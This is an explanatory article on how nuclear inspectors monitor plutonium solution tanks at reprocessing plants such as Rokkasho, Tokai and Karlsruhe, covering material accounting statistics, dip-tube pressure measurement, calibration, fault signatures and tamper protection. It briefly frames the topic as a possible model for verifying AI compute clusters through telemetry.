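# Solution monitoring of tanks in nuclear reprocessing plants, and whether telemetry from AI clusters could do the same job

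## Why a reprocessing plant needs more than plutonium accounting

Nuclear reprocessing is the chemical treatment of spent reactor fuel to recover the plutonium and uranium left in it. The plutonium can be used in new reactor fuel or in bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to reprocessing plants in countries that have promised not to make nuclear weapons, to check that they keep that promise. This work is usually called safeguards. In *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, a review of four decades of this work written for the US Department of Energy, Ehinger and Johnson (2009) judged the plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, the largest and most complex case the Agency had faced.

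Most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is dissolved in acid and moves from tank to tank behind thick concrete, where nobody can go. Solution monitoring is the frequent, automatic measurement of the level, density and temperature of the liquid in those tanks. Inspectors use the readings to work out where liquid has gone, then compare the result with the operator's declaration, the formal statement of what the plant holds, what has moved and what the plant has been doing. At Rokkasho the readings come from just under a hundred of the plant's hundreds of vessels. Large AI computing clusters produce records of power draw and of how busy the chips are, which look comparable, and inspectors checking some future agreement on AI might want to use them in a similar way. Whether they could depends partly on what tank readings do for nuclear inspectors. Those readings matter because the older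 method, counting the plutonium, has a weakness.

Rokkasho has yet to open. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), the operator, began building the plant in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997. It ran hot tests with real spent fuel from 2006 to 2008, and trouble with the furnace that melts radioactive waste into glass delayed the test programme by about three and a half years. Japan tightened its safety standards after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and the regulator is still reviewing the plant against them. In August 2024 JNFL postponed completion for the 27th time, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027*. In May 2026 Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) quoted the governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant stands,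 as saying that completion "will definitely be delayed" again, though the government's chief spokesman held to the date. Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026) reported that by 3 July an official of the national energy agency had told the governor that completion might slip, and the governor had asked for a more achievable schedule. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026) shows that on 7 September JNFL was still preparing the amended design application it must file before the review can end. JNFL now intends to begin treating solutions and liquid waste before completion instead of after it, according to a progress sheet of 28 July, *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026). This affects inspectors directly, because liquid may be moving through the tanks some time before anyone cuts up new fuel.

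### From spent fuel to powder

Spent fuel reaches the plant in casks and waits under water in storage ponds. It comes in assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods, each marked with an identification number. At this stage inspectors track whole assemblies, using cameras above the ponds and radiation detectors in the unloading canals to record every one that passes. The reactor's operator has calculated how much plutonium the fuel contains, but nobody has measured it.

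A crane then tips the assembly into a shearing machine, which chops the rods into short pieces that drop into hot nitric acid. The acid dissolves the fuel but not the metal casing, and the operator packs the pieces of casing, called hulls, into drums as waste. A little plutonium goes with them. Inspectors estimate how much by counting neutrons from curium, another heavy element in spent fuel, assuming that curium and plutonium occur in the hulls in the same proportion as in the dissolved fuel. Specialists were still arguing about that assumption when Ehinger and Johnson wrote.

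The liquid passes through filters to the input accountability tank, a carefully calibrated vessel where the operator measures and records what enters the process. The operator determines the volume of the batch, has a laboratory measure the plutonium concentration in samples, and multiplies the two to get the amount of plutonium. This is the first high-accuracy measurement in the plant, and it is so important that the Japanese side built an exact copy of the tank at a demonstration facility, before installing the real one, to learn how well it could measure.

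The next step is solvent extraction. Rokkasho does much of this in pulsed columns, tall vessels in which the acid meets an oily solvent while pulses of pressure break one liquid into droplets inside the other. Uranium and plutonium cross into the solvent. The fission products, fragments of split atoms that give spent fuel most of its radioactivity, stay in the acid and eventually go to the glass furnace. A later step changes the plutonium's chemical state so that it crosses back into acid while the uranium stays in the solvent. An evaporator then concentrates the plutonium solution, and the operator measures the product in an output accountability tank, using volume and samples as at the input.

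In the last stage, conversion, the operator mixes the plutonium solution with uranium solution and heats it to a dry powder called mixed oxide, or MOX, the raw material for a type of reactor fuel. Machines in sealed cabinets put the powder into cans and load three cans into each canister. Inspectors weigh each canister and measure its plutonium from the neutrons it emits. After that, they can go back to counting numbered objects. The canisters may be stored for a long time. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *On the Revised Medium-Term Implementation Plan for Spent Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2026) cites the operators' estimate that it takes about four years from recovering plutonium at Rokkasho to delivering it to a power station as fuel.

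Plutonium has no identifying number between the shearing of the fuel and the canning of the product. In normal operation, the operator can split a batch of solution, merge it with another, dilute it or send it back for a second pass. Safeguards are hardest in this part of the process, where the tanks are.

### What the inspectors have to catch

Diversion means secretly removing material that the state has declared. Misuse means running a declared plant for undeclared purposes, such as dissolving undeclared fuel and removing the plutonium. Plutonium accounting can in principle detect diversion, but it may miss misuse, because plutonium that enters and leaves the plant unrecorded does not affect the balance.

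The Agency sets its detection goals in significant quantities, the amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. The Agency's general goal is to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium, including plutonium in MOX powder, within a month, and of that much plutonium in spent fuel within three months. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into a weapon part. A state might take the 8 kg all at once (abrupt diversion) or take about 22 g a day for a year (protracted diversion). Protracted diversion is much harder to notice.

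At Rokkasho, the operator fixes a cut-off time each month and declares where all the plutonium is at that moment. Inspectors would like to test the declaration by sampling tanks at random, but the plant's automatic sampling system has little capacity to draw from several vessels at once, so they cannot collect a statistically adequate number of samples at a single cut-off. As a compromise, they planned smaller checks about every ten days, when most of the solution is in tanks where they can verify it.

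### The balance and its error

The books work like those of any store. The inspectors and the operator take what was there at the start of a period, add receipts, subtract shipments (waste included) and subtract what is there at the end:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

If a plant starts with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 495 kg and finishes with 52 kg, then 3 kg are unaccounted for. The difference may come from measurement error rather than theft, since all four figures are measured and each measurement is a little off. Even a plant where nothing has been stolen will show some difference, positive or negative, in nearly every period. Inspectors have to judge whether a given difference is larger than measurement error would produce.

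Some of the error has ordinary causes. At Karlsruhe in Germany, where a small reprocessing plant ran from 1971 to 1990, the Agency learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so specks of undissolved fuel went unmeasured. Inspectors suspected that these specks explained part of the gap between the reactor's figure for the incoming plutonium and the plant's own. The specks then travelled through the process into the high-level waste, where they added to the material unaccounted for. Other plutonium sits in pipes, pumps and evaporators, where nobody can measure it directly while the plant runs. JNFL built scale models of the extraction columns and the plutonium evaporator to work out formulas for what they contain at any moment. The instruments that check hulls, glass canisters and crates of waste give only what Ehinger and Johnson call a semi-quantitative result.

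How the errors add up matters more than where they come from. Statisticians describe the spread of an error by its standard deviation, written σ, and if the errors in the four terms are independent their squares add:

σ²(material unaccounted for) = σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing)

The totals for receipts and shipments are sums over many batches, so random and systematic errors affect them very differently. If each of 400 batches has its own random error of 1%, the errors largely cancel, and the error on the year's total is 1% divided by the square root of 400, or 0.05%. But if the tank's calibration is wrong by 0.5%, every batch is wrong in the same direction, and the year's total is also wrong by 0.5%, however many batches the plant processes. The systematic error in kilograms therefore grows in proportion to throughput, while the significant quantity stays at 8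 kg.

Inspectors also need to know σ to judge a balance, and they depend on the operator for much of that knowledge. Ehinger and Johnson write that when the Agency began drawing up more frequent balances at Tokai, Japan's older and smaller reprocessing plant, the lack of reliable figures for the operator's measurement errors was a major problem.

### Eight hundred bombs' worth a year

JNFL published its current operating plan, *六ヶ所再処理施設およびＭＯＸ燃料加工施設 暫定操業計画*, in January 2026, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* summarizes it in English. JNFL expects to reprocess 70 t of fuel in fiscal year 2027 and recover 0.6 t of plutonium. It expects to reprocess 170 t in 2028, 90 t in 2029 and 400 t in 2030, when it would recover 3.2 t of plutonium. The plan measures fuel by the weight of uranium it held before going into the reactor. The 2030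 figures work out to 8 kg of plutonium per tonne, so each tonne of spent fuel holds about one significant quantity.

The design rate is 800 t a year. At the same yield, the plant would separate about 6.4 t of plutonium annually, or 800 significant quantities of 8 kg each. One significant quantity would be 0.125% of the year's flow, and the plant would separate that much roughly every eleven hours, averaged over the whole year.

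The plant has never run at full rate, so its balance error at that rate cannot be observed and has to be estimated. The usual planning figure for plutonium in reprocessing is a standard deviation of about 1% of throughput, which at the design rate is 64 kg, or eight significant quantities. This figure is a convention, and a well-run modern plant might do better, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact value.

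Suppose inspectors sound an alarm whenever the material unaccounted for exceeds 1.645σ. If the errors are normally distributed, a plant with no diversion will set off a false alarm 5% of the time. With σ at 64 kg, the alarm threshold is about 105 kg. If a state removes 8 kg over the year, the expected difference rises from zero to 8 kg, and the chance of an alarm, called the detection probability, rises from 5% to only about 6%. The loss would have to be 3.29σ, or about 211 kg, for the detection probability to reach 95%. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with the same probability would require a σ of about 2.4 kg, or 0.04% of throughput, which is about 1/26 of the 64 kg planning figure.

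The table repeats the calculation for smaller flows to show how the difficulty arose, keeping the 1% error and the 5% false-alarm rate throughout. The Karlsruhe row uses the plant's annual throughput of about 30 t of fuel and 300 kg of plutonium.

| Plant and year | Fuel, t | Plutonium, t | Significant quantities | σ at 1%, kg | Loss caught 95% of the time, kg | Chance of catching 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
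| Karlsruhe, typical year | 30 | 0.3 | 38 | 3 | 10 | 85% |
| Rokkasho, 2027 plan | 70 | 0.6 | 75 | 6 | 20 | 38% |
| Rokkasho, 2028 plan | 170 | 1.4 | 175 | 14 | 46 | 14% |
| Rokkasho, 2030 plan | 400 | 3.2 | 400 | 32 | 105 | 8% |
| Rokkasho, design rate | 800 | 6.4 | 800 | 64 | 211 | 6% |

An annual plutonium balance was almost enough by itself at Karlsruhe, but at Rokkasho it falls short from the first planned year. The low-throughput rows probably make the method look better than it is, because some errors, such as those in the amount of solution left in the equipment, do not shrink when the plant processes less fuel.

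One remedy is to draw up balances more often. Near-real-time accountancy does this every few days or weeks while the plant runs, so each balance covers less plutonium and a sudden loss stands out better. It helps less against a slow loss, because a systematic error repeats from one balance to the next and can hide small, repeated thefts. Burr, Coulter and Wangen, all from Los Alamos National Laboratory, write in *Simulation and Analysis of Plutonium Reprocessing Plant Data* that plants with a large throughput will find it difficult to meet the Agency's goals for protracted (slow) diversion by materials accounting alone. They give this as the reason the Agency was considering solution monitoring as a supplement.

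### Operations as declared

According to Ehinger and Johnson, those who planned the safeguards at Rokkasho had always recognised that the available measurements would be too insensitive to detect, statistically, either the diversion of a significant quantity or the misuse of a plant this large. They responded with a programme of further measures called "Operations as Declared".

A plutonium balance tests whether the kilograms add up. But anyone who wants to remove plutonium from a reprocessing plant, or to run undeclared fuel through it, has to do something physical, such as transferring liquid at an odd hour or sending it along an unusual route. Such acts may be far easier to notice than their effect on an annual total, so inspectors also check whether the plant runs as the operator has said it does. They use cameras and radiation detectors on the routes that material takes, random samples,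 short-notice visits and access to selected operating records. Ehinger and Johnson also want the operator to declare in advance what the waste streams should contain, including neptunium, americium and curium, so that inspectors can sample the waste and see whether it matches. An unexpected mixture would suggest that the plant had been dissolving different fuel or treating it differently. This kind of check can help reveal misuse, which the balance cannot detect.

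Safeguards beyond plutonium accounting have drawbacks. Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras, and reviewing the pictures takes inspectors a great deal of time even with software to help. The result is also less definite than a plutonium balance, whose false-alarm rate and detection probability can be stated in advance. Ehinger and Johnson claim only "added assurance" for the wider programme and attach no probability to it. They also rate trained inspectors who are present in the plant and familiar with it more highly than any of the equipment.

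Tank readings had proved useful for this purpose well before Rokkasho. At Karlsruhe, pen recorders plotted the readings on paper strips, and inspectors copied down by hand the events they saw on the charts of 25 selected tanks. They used these notes several times to resolve a discrepancy or confirm the operator's declarations. The charts belonged to the operator and had no protection against tampering. But to support a false account, the operator would have had to forge consistent traces on several recorders at once, which Ehinger and Johnson thought would have taken great effort.

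## How air pressure gives the level, density, volume and mass of a solution

Radiation and acid would soon ruin electronics inside a reprocessing tank, and no technician could go in to replace a failed sensor. Designers therefore put almost nothing inside except open-ended steel tubes and a thermocouple, a pair of joined wires that measures temperature. The pressure gauges are in an ordinary room, and thin air-filled pipes connect them to the tubes.

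*Volume Measurement System for Plutonium Nitrate Solution and its Uncertainty* (Hosoma, 2010) describes such a system at a facility next to the Tokai reprocessing plant that turned plutonium solution into powder. The tank received plutonium in batches of about 55 kg and held 300 litres when filled to 1.2 m. It stood in a basement cell, with its gauges on the second floor, about 11 m higher. Every tube entered through the top, so the tank had no joints below the liquid level that could leak. Replacing a gauge took a couple of days until the operator rearranged the pipes in 2004, after which technicians could do it in an hour.

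### Three tubes and a stream of air

A dip tube reaches down into the liquid and is open at the bottom. Compressed air flows slowly down it and bubbles out of the tip, where it has to match the pressure of the liquid at that depth. The air moves so slowly that its pressure is almost the same at the top of the tube as at the tip, so a gauge at the top can measure the liquid's pressure without touching the liquid. At Tokai the flow was 6 to 7 litres an hour, or about one bubble a second.

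A single tube is not enough, because the pressure at its tip depends on both the depth of the liquid and its density. Two metres of a light solution can produce the same pressure as a metre and a half of a heavy one. Each tank therefore has three tubes. The lower tube ends near the bottom, and the upper tube ends a fixed distance above it, often about 25 cm. The vapour tube ends in the space above the liquid. The pressure there has to be measured because ventilation keeps it slightly below that of the surrounding rooms, by about 0.5 kPa at Tokai.

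The system uses two differences between the three pressures. The level pressure is the pressure in the lower tube minus that in the vapour tube. The density pressure is the pressure in the lower tube minus that in the upper tube.

### From two pressures to kilograms

The pressure of a liquid increases with depth by its density times g, the acceleration due to gravity. Between the two submerged tips, the depth is known and the density is not, so the density pressure gives the density. The other quantities follow in order:

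density = density pressure ÷ (g × distance between the tips)

level above the lower tip = level pressure ÷ (density × g)

volume = calibration curve, read at that level

mass = volume × density

Suppose the tips are 0.25 m apart and the density pressure is 3,187 Pa. With g at 9.807 m/s², the density is 3,187 ÷ (9.807 × 0.25), or 1,300 kg/m³. If the level pressure is 25,497 Pa, the liquid stands 25,497 ÷ (1,300 × 9.807), or 2.00 m, above the lower tip. In a straight-walled tank with a floor area of 4 m², that is 8 m³ of solution, with a mass of 10,400 kg.

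In a tank of this shape the density cancels out of the mass. The volume is the area times the level, and the level already contains a division by density:

mass = density × area × level pressure ÷ (density × g) = area × level pressure ÷ g

This gives 4 × 25,497 ÷ 9.807, which is again 10,400 kg. The level pressure is the weight of liquid on each square metre, whether the solution is deep and light or shallow and heavy.

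An error in density therefore affects the calculated volume much more than the mass. If the density in the example comes out 1% too high, at 1,313 kg/m³, the calculated level drops to 1.98 m and the volume to 7.92 m³, which is about 80 litres too low, but the calculated mass is still 10,400 kg. Real tanks are not perfectly straight, so the cancellation is only approximate. If another 100 litres lay below the lower tip, the same 1% error would make the calculated mass wrong by 1.3 kg in more than 10 tonnes.

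This is useful because density is the weaker of the two measurements. In Hosoma's measurements with plutonium solution in the tank, the level pressure was about 17 kPa and the density pressure only about 3 kPa, so an error of a few pascals is proportionally nearly six times larger for the density.

None of these figures gives the amount of plutonium, which still depends on laboratory samples.

### Calibrating with weighed water

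The calibration curve converts level into volume. To make the curve, the operator starts with an empty tank, adds known amounts of liquid and records the pressures after each addition. A curve calculated from the drawings would not be accurate enough, because tanks have sloping or dished bottoms and pipes inside them.

The Tokai operator did this in 1982, with inspectors present, before any plutonium reached the tank. The operator and inspectors looked through a hole in the top to confirm that the tank was empty. Staff had prepared about 350 litres of purified water the day before so that its temperature would settle. They weighed the supply pot, which held around 100 kg, to within 10 g before and after each addition. They disconnected the pump's cable and hose for each weighing, because even a slack cable pulls slightly on a balance. They also wetted the feed line in advance so that it would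 not retain part of the first addition, and waited for stray drops to roll down the tank floor before reading the gauges. They filled the tank this way three times. The formulas they fitted to the results agreed with the weighed amounts to within 0.04 litres at the normal filling level and 0.15 litres at any level.

Calibration with water also gives the distance between the lower and upper tips, which can be calculated from the density pressure because the density of water is well known. This distance was the largest single source of uncertainty in Hosoma's volumes, because water produced a density pressure of only about 2 kPa and any error in the distance carries over into every later density.

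The operator cannot easily repeat the calibration. Pure water can make leftover plutonium clump into a polymer, so later checks at Tokai used dilute nitric acid. It was also hard to prove that the tank was completely clean beforehand. Ehinger and Johnson report that inspectors at Rokkasho observed three full calibration runs for the most important vessels and at least one for others, and worked from the operator's data for the rest. Crews often set up the equipment inside cells that would later be closed permanently, so future checks will have to feed liquid in from the corridors, sometimes through different pipes.

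A poor curve can give impossible results. *Analysis of ICPP Process Monitoring System Data Collected During August-October, 1981* (Harris, Cartan and colleagues, 1982) examines records from the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant, which recovered uranium from spent fuel for the US government. The plant's computer used straight-line formulas for most tanks. After operators emptied one of the large input tanks, the computer calculated that it held minus 64 litres. The formula did not apply so near the bottom, and the density reading had also failed because the upper tip was out of the liquid.

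### The liquid left at the bottom

Emptying a tank usually leaves some solution behind, which engineers call the heel. The next batch mixes with it, so the operator has to subtract the heel's plutonium to know how much arrived. At Tokai the heel contained a few hundred grams of plutonium, several times the error the operator was aiming for in the volume. The tank floor sloped to keep the heel small. The operator calculated the heel's volume from the level pressure just after emptying and the density measured just before, because the upper tip was no longer submerged once the tank had been emptied. The operator then used the previous batch's plutonium concentration to work out how much plutonium the heel contained.

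The lower tube at Tokai reached the bottom of the tank. If a tube ends higher up, liquid below its tip produces no level pressure. A calibration that begins with an empty tank includes the volume below the tip, but once the surface falls below that point, the pressure can't be used to measure how much liquid is left.

### Temperature, air and bubbles

The Tokai solution was usually at 36 to 38 °C, while the calibration water had been at 21.5 °C and the laboratory used its own reference temperature. These differences distort the results, as do several effects of the air. Hosoma estimated the size of each distortion for typical conditions.

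| Source of error | Typical conditions | Size | Treatment at Tokai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution expands | Tank and laboratory 6 °C apart | 0.42% | Corrected |
| Air in the tubes has weight | Gauges 11 m above the tank | 0.13% | Corrected |
| Tank expands | 16 °C warmer than at calibration | 0.08% | Left, because the bubble effect offsets more than half |
| Bubbles need extra pressure | Plutonium solution instead of water | 0.05% | Left, for the same reason |
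| Friction in the tubes | Slow air flow | 0.001% | Ignored |

Plutonium solution expands by about 0.07% per degree, so six degrees of warming would add more than a litre to a full Tokai tank without adding any plutonium. If the laboratory reports the concentration per litre at its own temperature, the operator has to convert the tank volume to that temperature. Hosoma's method multiplies the tank volume by the density in the tank and divides by the density in the laboratory. Both densities are measured, so the correction does not depend on the thermometer or on a textbook expansion rate.

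The steel expands much less. A warmer tank is slightly wider, so the same liquid stands lower, and a curve made in the cool tank gives too small a volume. Harris and colleagues derive the correction. If F is the calibration curve, H the measured level, T the rise in temperature since calibration and a the expansion of steel per degree, then:

volume = (1 + 3aT) × F(H ÷ (1 + aT))

The distance between the tips also grows, by the factor 1 + aT, and the density formula has to allow for that.

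Air pressure inside a tube falls by about 0.13% over a height of 11 m, so the gauges read low by that proportion. Without a correction, the calculated mass in the worked example would be about 14 kg too low. Bubbles make the gauges read high, because releasing one takes between 10 and 60 Pa more than the pressure of the liquid alone. The air has to push the surface below the tip and overcome surface tension. The calibration in water already includes most of this excess, so the remaining error is only the difference in excess between water and plutonium solution, about 8 Pa. The density pressure is almost unaffected, because the excess is nearly the same in both submerged tubes and cancels in the subtraction.

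Gravity varies too, by about 0.2% from place to place, so the operator must measure the local value or estimate it carefully.

### Keeping the gauges honest

A gauge may show a pressure difference when there is none, usually because its temperature has changed. The Tokai gauges contained a quartz crystal that vibrates more slowly as the pressure on it rises, and they sat in a water bath kept within 1 °C. To adjust the zero, electric valves cut the gauge off from the tubes and joined its two sides, so that the true difference was zero. The electronics then took the gauge's reading as the new zero. Closing the valves trapped air under pressure, which shifted the zero, so Hosoma's team programmed the valves to release this air into the vapour tube first.

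The same valves let technicians connect a dead-weight tester, which produces an accurately known pressure by loading a piston with known weights. They compared the gauges with it once a month and before important measurements, and normally accepted a difference of up to 2 Pa, the pressure of a layer of water 0.2 mm deep. Bubbling alone made the readings fluctuate by about ten times the target error. The operator reduced the fluctuation to about 1 Pa by passing the air through an injection needle into a one-litre vessel, then averaging the readings over 5 to 15 seconds.

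### What faults look like in the record

Inspectors watching a tank at rest need to distinguish real losses of liquid from changes that only look like losses. The table shows the effects of some common disturbances on the 8 m³ example tank. The figures are calculated from the formulas, assuming that solution expands by 0.07% per degree and that only water evaporates.

| What happens | Density, kg/m³ | Volume, m³ | Mass, kg |
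|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,300 | 8.00 | 10,400 |
| Lower tube partly plugged, reads 100 Pa high | 1,341 | 7.79 | 10,441 |
| Upper tube partly plugged, reads 100 Pa high | 1,259 | 8.26 | 10,400 |
| Stirring makes upper tube read 5 Pa low | 1,302 | 7.99 | 10,400 |
| Solution warms by 10 °C | 1,291 | 8.06 | 10,400 |
| 100 kg of water evaporates | 1,304 | 7.90 | 10,300 |
| Someone removes 100 litres | 1,300 | 7.90 | 10,270 |

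**Plugged tubes.** Solution creeps into the tip of the tube each time a bubble breaks away, and the air dries it into a crust. The crust narrows the opening, so the air needs more pressure to get through. A plug in the lower tube raises both the level pressure and the density pressure. In the example, the calculated volume falls by more than 200 litres while the calculated mass rises slightly, which no real movement of liquid would cause. Plugs at Tokai developed over several hours, and the readings shifted faster and fluctuated more as the plugs grew.

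In the Idaho records, one storage tank's density signal climbed and became noisy when a plug formed, then dropped back when the plug cleared, although nobody had added anything to the tank. The calculated volume jumped several times, and Harris and colleagues warn that inspectors could easily mistake one of the jumps for someone adding about 100 litres and taking them out again. In another tank, a temporary plug coincided with a real transfer of about 700 litres, and the volume received did not match the volume sent. The Tokai operator moistened the air to prevent plugs and cleared them with nitric acid and sharp bursts of air, but they kept coming back.

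**A faster air flow** loses more pressure to friction, so the gauge reads high. In a clean tube the effect is tiny. Ten times the Tokai flow would add about 2 Pa to the level pressure, if friction rises in proportion to flow. In a narrowed tube the effect is much larger, because the loss grows with the fourth power of the narrowing, so an opening half as wide loses sixteen times as much. A sudden change in flow would then appear as a step in the readings, whereas a plug makes them climb gradually. If the flow stopped and the air left in the tube leaked away, liquid would rise into the tube and the reading would fall as though the tank were draining. At Rokkasho, instruments check the air flow on the input and output accountability tanks.

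When the liquid drops below the upper tip, the upper tube gives the same pressure as the vapour tube. The density pressure then equals the level pressure, and the formulas return a level equal to the distance between the tips, however little liquid remains. If the example tank drained to 0.10 m, the calculated level would stay at 0.25 m and the calculated volume at 1 m³, although the true volume would be 0.4 m³. The calculated density would be an impossible 520 kg/m³, but the calculated mass of 520 kg would still be correct.

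The Idaho density gauges worked only over a limited range, so their errors were less regular. Operators there sent four batches of roughly 29, 18, 43 and 32 litres into a tank they had just emptied. The calculated additions were 44, 58, 16 and 32 litres. Only the last was correct, because the third batch had covered the upper tip. The Tokai computer avoided the problem by using the last good density whenever the two pressures were equal, which is reasonable unless the incoming solution has a different density.

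**Mixing.** Radiation from plutonium splits water and produces hydrogen, so the Tokai operator stirred the solution slowly with air almost constantly. The current helped bubbles break away from the upper tube at a lower pressure, which raised the calculated density and lowered the calculated volume. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), which ran the facility, put the volume error at about 0.2%. The error disappeared when the operator briefly stopped stirring to take accurate measurements. When JAEA plotted mass instead of volume, the error almost disappeared and the slow loss by evaporation became easy to see.

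The Tokai tanks normally lost about 0.1 litre or more a day to evaporation, at a rate that depended on the ventilation and hardly at all on the level. If the solution held 55 kg of plutonium in 300 litres, 0.1 litre would contain about 18 g, close to the 22 g a day that would be removed in a protracted diversion lasting a year. Evaporation raises the density because the plutonium stays behind, whereas removing solution leaves the density unchanged. After ten days the difference in density would be about 0.1%, roughly the random error of the density measurement, so inspectors would have to wait longer to tell the two apart. They can do better by learning each tank's normal evaporation rate and looking for departures from it.

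Heating a solution changes its volume without changing its mass much. Idaho operators heated one tank almost to boiling while cleaning up after a run. The solution's density fell and its calculated volume rose, although the contents stayed almost the same, with only a little boiling away.

Faults also arise between the tank and the computer. The Idaho data had a gap during one transfer of 67 litres, so only the levels before and after showed that it had happened. Gauges age as well. At Tokai, monthly records showed a quick shift in one gauge's crystal frequency at zero pressure before the gauge failed in 2008. Staff then checked the others, found a weaker shift in a 24-year-old gauge, and replaced it while it was still working.

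### The sheaths in Rokkasho's input tank

A fault in a tank's design is harder to fix. The builders of Rokkasho had fitted sheaths around the dip tubes of the input accountability tank to hold them steady during mixing. During cold commissioning, when the plant ran without spent fuel, staff discovered that air from the bubbling was collecting under the sheaths and making the pressure readings wrong. At the IAEA's request, the operator cut the sheaths away, which was expensive and took a long time.

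Ehinger and Johnson do not give the size of the error. Trapped air probably moved the boundary between air and liquid away from the tip, so the pressure no longer corresponded to a known depth. Calibration might have removed a constant error, but not the changing error from a pocket that grew and emptied. Building an exact copy of the tank beforehand had not prevented the problem. If it had been found only after the first spent fuel arrived, workers could not have entered the cell to cut anything.

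### How accurate one tank can be

The international target for measuring volume with dip tubes was a standard deviation of 0.2% for systematic error and 0.3% for random error. Hosoma achieved a systematic error below 0.074% (about 40 g of plutonium in a 55 kg batch) and a random error of 0.13% (about 70 g), and proposed 0.1% and 0.15% as new targets. The laboratory's concentration measurement adds an error of 0.1% to 0.2%.

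These figures come from the system's developer and from one small, very carefully run tank, but they are based on long use, and inspectors saw the calibration results. Hosoma calculated a random error of 0.091% from the original tank calibration and 108 later checks of the gauges against the dead-weight tester. The gauge checks had missed another source of error. In 49 cases the laboratory had measured a sample's density with a different kind of instrument, and its results differed from the tank's by more than the known errors could explain. Hosoma suspected small deposits that formed on the tube tips and later fell off, and added 0.09% for them. Yearly checks with nitric acid suggested that corrosion had also widened the tank by at most a few hundredths of a millimetre, enough to change the volume by about 0.05%.

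Ehinger and Johnson report a volume uncertainty of ±0.05% at Rokkasho, reached during commissioning, which would be ±4 litres in the example tank. The figure applies only to the 12 most important process vessels, where, according to Plenteda of the IAEA, the inspectors' own gauges connect directly to the operator's dip tubes. Most of the other 80 or so vessels have ordinary industrial gauges. Ehinger and Johnson do not separate random from systematic error or say how many standard deviations the ±0.05% represents. The Tokai results reflect years of deposits and wear, so they are probably a better guide to how an accountability tank will perform in long service.

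Monitoring a tank at rest is less demanding than measuring its contents for nuclear material accounting. An inspector compares each reading with earlier ones from the same tank, and a calibration error affects them all in nearly the same way, so it mostly cancels. Random scatter and slow drift remain. The random error in Hosoma's level pressure was 2.2 Pa out of 17 kPa, or 0.013%. In a full Tokai tank, that corresponds to about 40 millilitres of solution, which is less than a day's evaporation. Ordinary plant instruments are less precise. The calculated volume of a 3,000-litre tank at Idaho varied over a range of about 4 litres, even in quiet stretches of the record that Harris and colleagues chose to avoid spikes and gaps.

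## The instruments installed at Rokkasho and how their signals are protected

The engineers who produced the accuracy figures for Tokai and Idaho were reading their own instruments and had no need to worry about forgery. Inspectors do, because the operator whose declaration they are checking owns the tanks, the pipes and the building. Before they rely on a reading, they need to know that the gauge is working, that it is connected to the right tank and that nobody has altered the reading.

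### From pen charts to computers

The Agency first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York State. Its inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and copied readings from the operator's instruments. At Karlsruhe, inspectors later used the operator's pen charts. One advantage of these charts, according to Ehinger and Johnson, was that an inspector could tell at a glance what a part of the plant was doing, whereas inspectors at later plants had to search a database.

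The operator at Tokai spent about twenty years trying to replace the charts. *Development and Installation of Solution Measurement and Monitoring System (SMMS) at TRP* (Satoh, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2001) describes three systems. The first, developed between 1978 and 1981, collected so much data, including a signal whenever a valve opened or closed, that inspectors could not make practical use of it. The system also exposed more of the operator's know-how than an inspection required. The second, developed between 1982 and 1989, recorded only level, density and temperature. It ran in trials until 1998 but never became an inspection instrument, because the Agency had no assurance that its data were genuine.

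Engineers began designing the third system to the Agency's requirements in 1995 and installed it in 1999. It covers the input and output accountability tanks, seven tanks that store plutonium solution and a small pot used in sampling. The storage tanks can hold up to 1,000 kg of plutonium, or 125 significant quantities. A selector connects three or four storage tanks in turn to the same gauge, to save money and calibration work. The accountability tanks do not share gauges, so their record is more continuous.

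Each high-accuracy gauge takes a reading about every 1.25 seconds and is accurate to ±7 Pa, or about 3 kg of solution in a tank with a floor area of 4 m². A controller averages between 4 and 24 readings, and the system stores a record for every vessel every 30 seconds. The pot and three of the storage tanks have no density or temperature instruments, so the system records only their level.

The trials were still going on in 2001. Satoh and colleagues expected the system to spare inspectors many trips to read levels in the plant, and to reduce sampling if the Agency accepted it as a surveillance device.

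### Choosing the vessels

The Agency reviewed the design information for every vessel on Rokkasho's control system to decide which ones mattered for safeguards. It then took part in calibrating those vessels while checking that the plant matched its declared design.

Inspectors watched the calibration of the more important vessels. For the rest, the Agency fitted its own calibration equations to the operator's data. This would reveal a mistake in the operator's curve-fitting, but not a false figure for the amount of liquid added. Such an error might still show up later, because when liquid passed between that tank and its neighbours, the amount measured leaving one tank would repeatedly differ from the amount measured entering the other.

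A calibration is valid only while the tank and its pipes stay the same. Inspectors therefore need continuity of knowledge, the unbroken assurance that what they have verified has not changed since. At Rokkasho they traced and documented the critical pipes, and rechecked randomly chosen parts of the cells just before workers closed them for good. At the Agency's request, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, in Italy, developed a laser scanner that recorded a cell's layout digitally, so that inspectors could compare it with a later scan. When Ehinger and Johnson wrote, nobody had yet adapted the scanner for use in areas that had since become contaminated. They also say that the effort to maintain continuity of knowledge did not always succeed.

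The inspectors' solution record does not include the vessels left off the list. If the operator sent plutonium solution into one of them without declaring the transfer, inspectors would have to notice the loss from a monitored tank.

### Whose gauges

The decision about whose instruments to use goes back to the Large Scale Reprocessing (LASCAR) forum. Between 1988 and 1992, it brought together more than 50 specialists from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA to work out how to safeguard a plant of this size. They preferred that inspectors have their own instruments, but accepted that limited money and space would sometimes force inspectors to use the operator's. In that case, they wanted the instruments properly protected against tampering.

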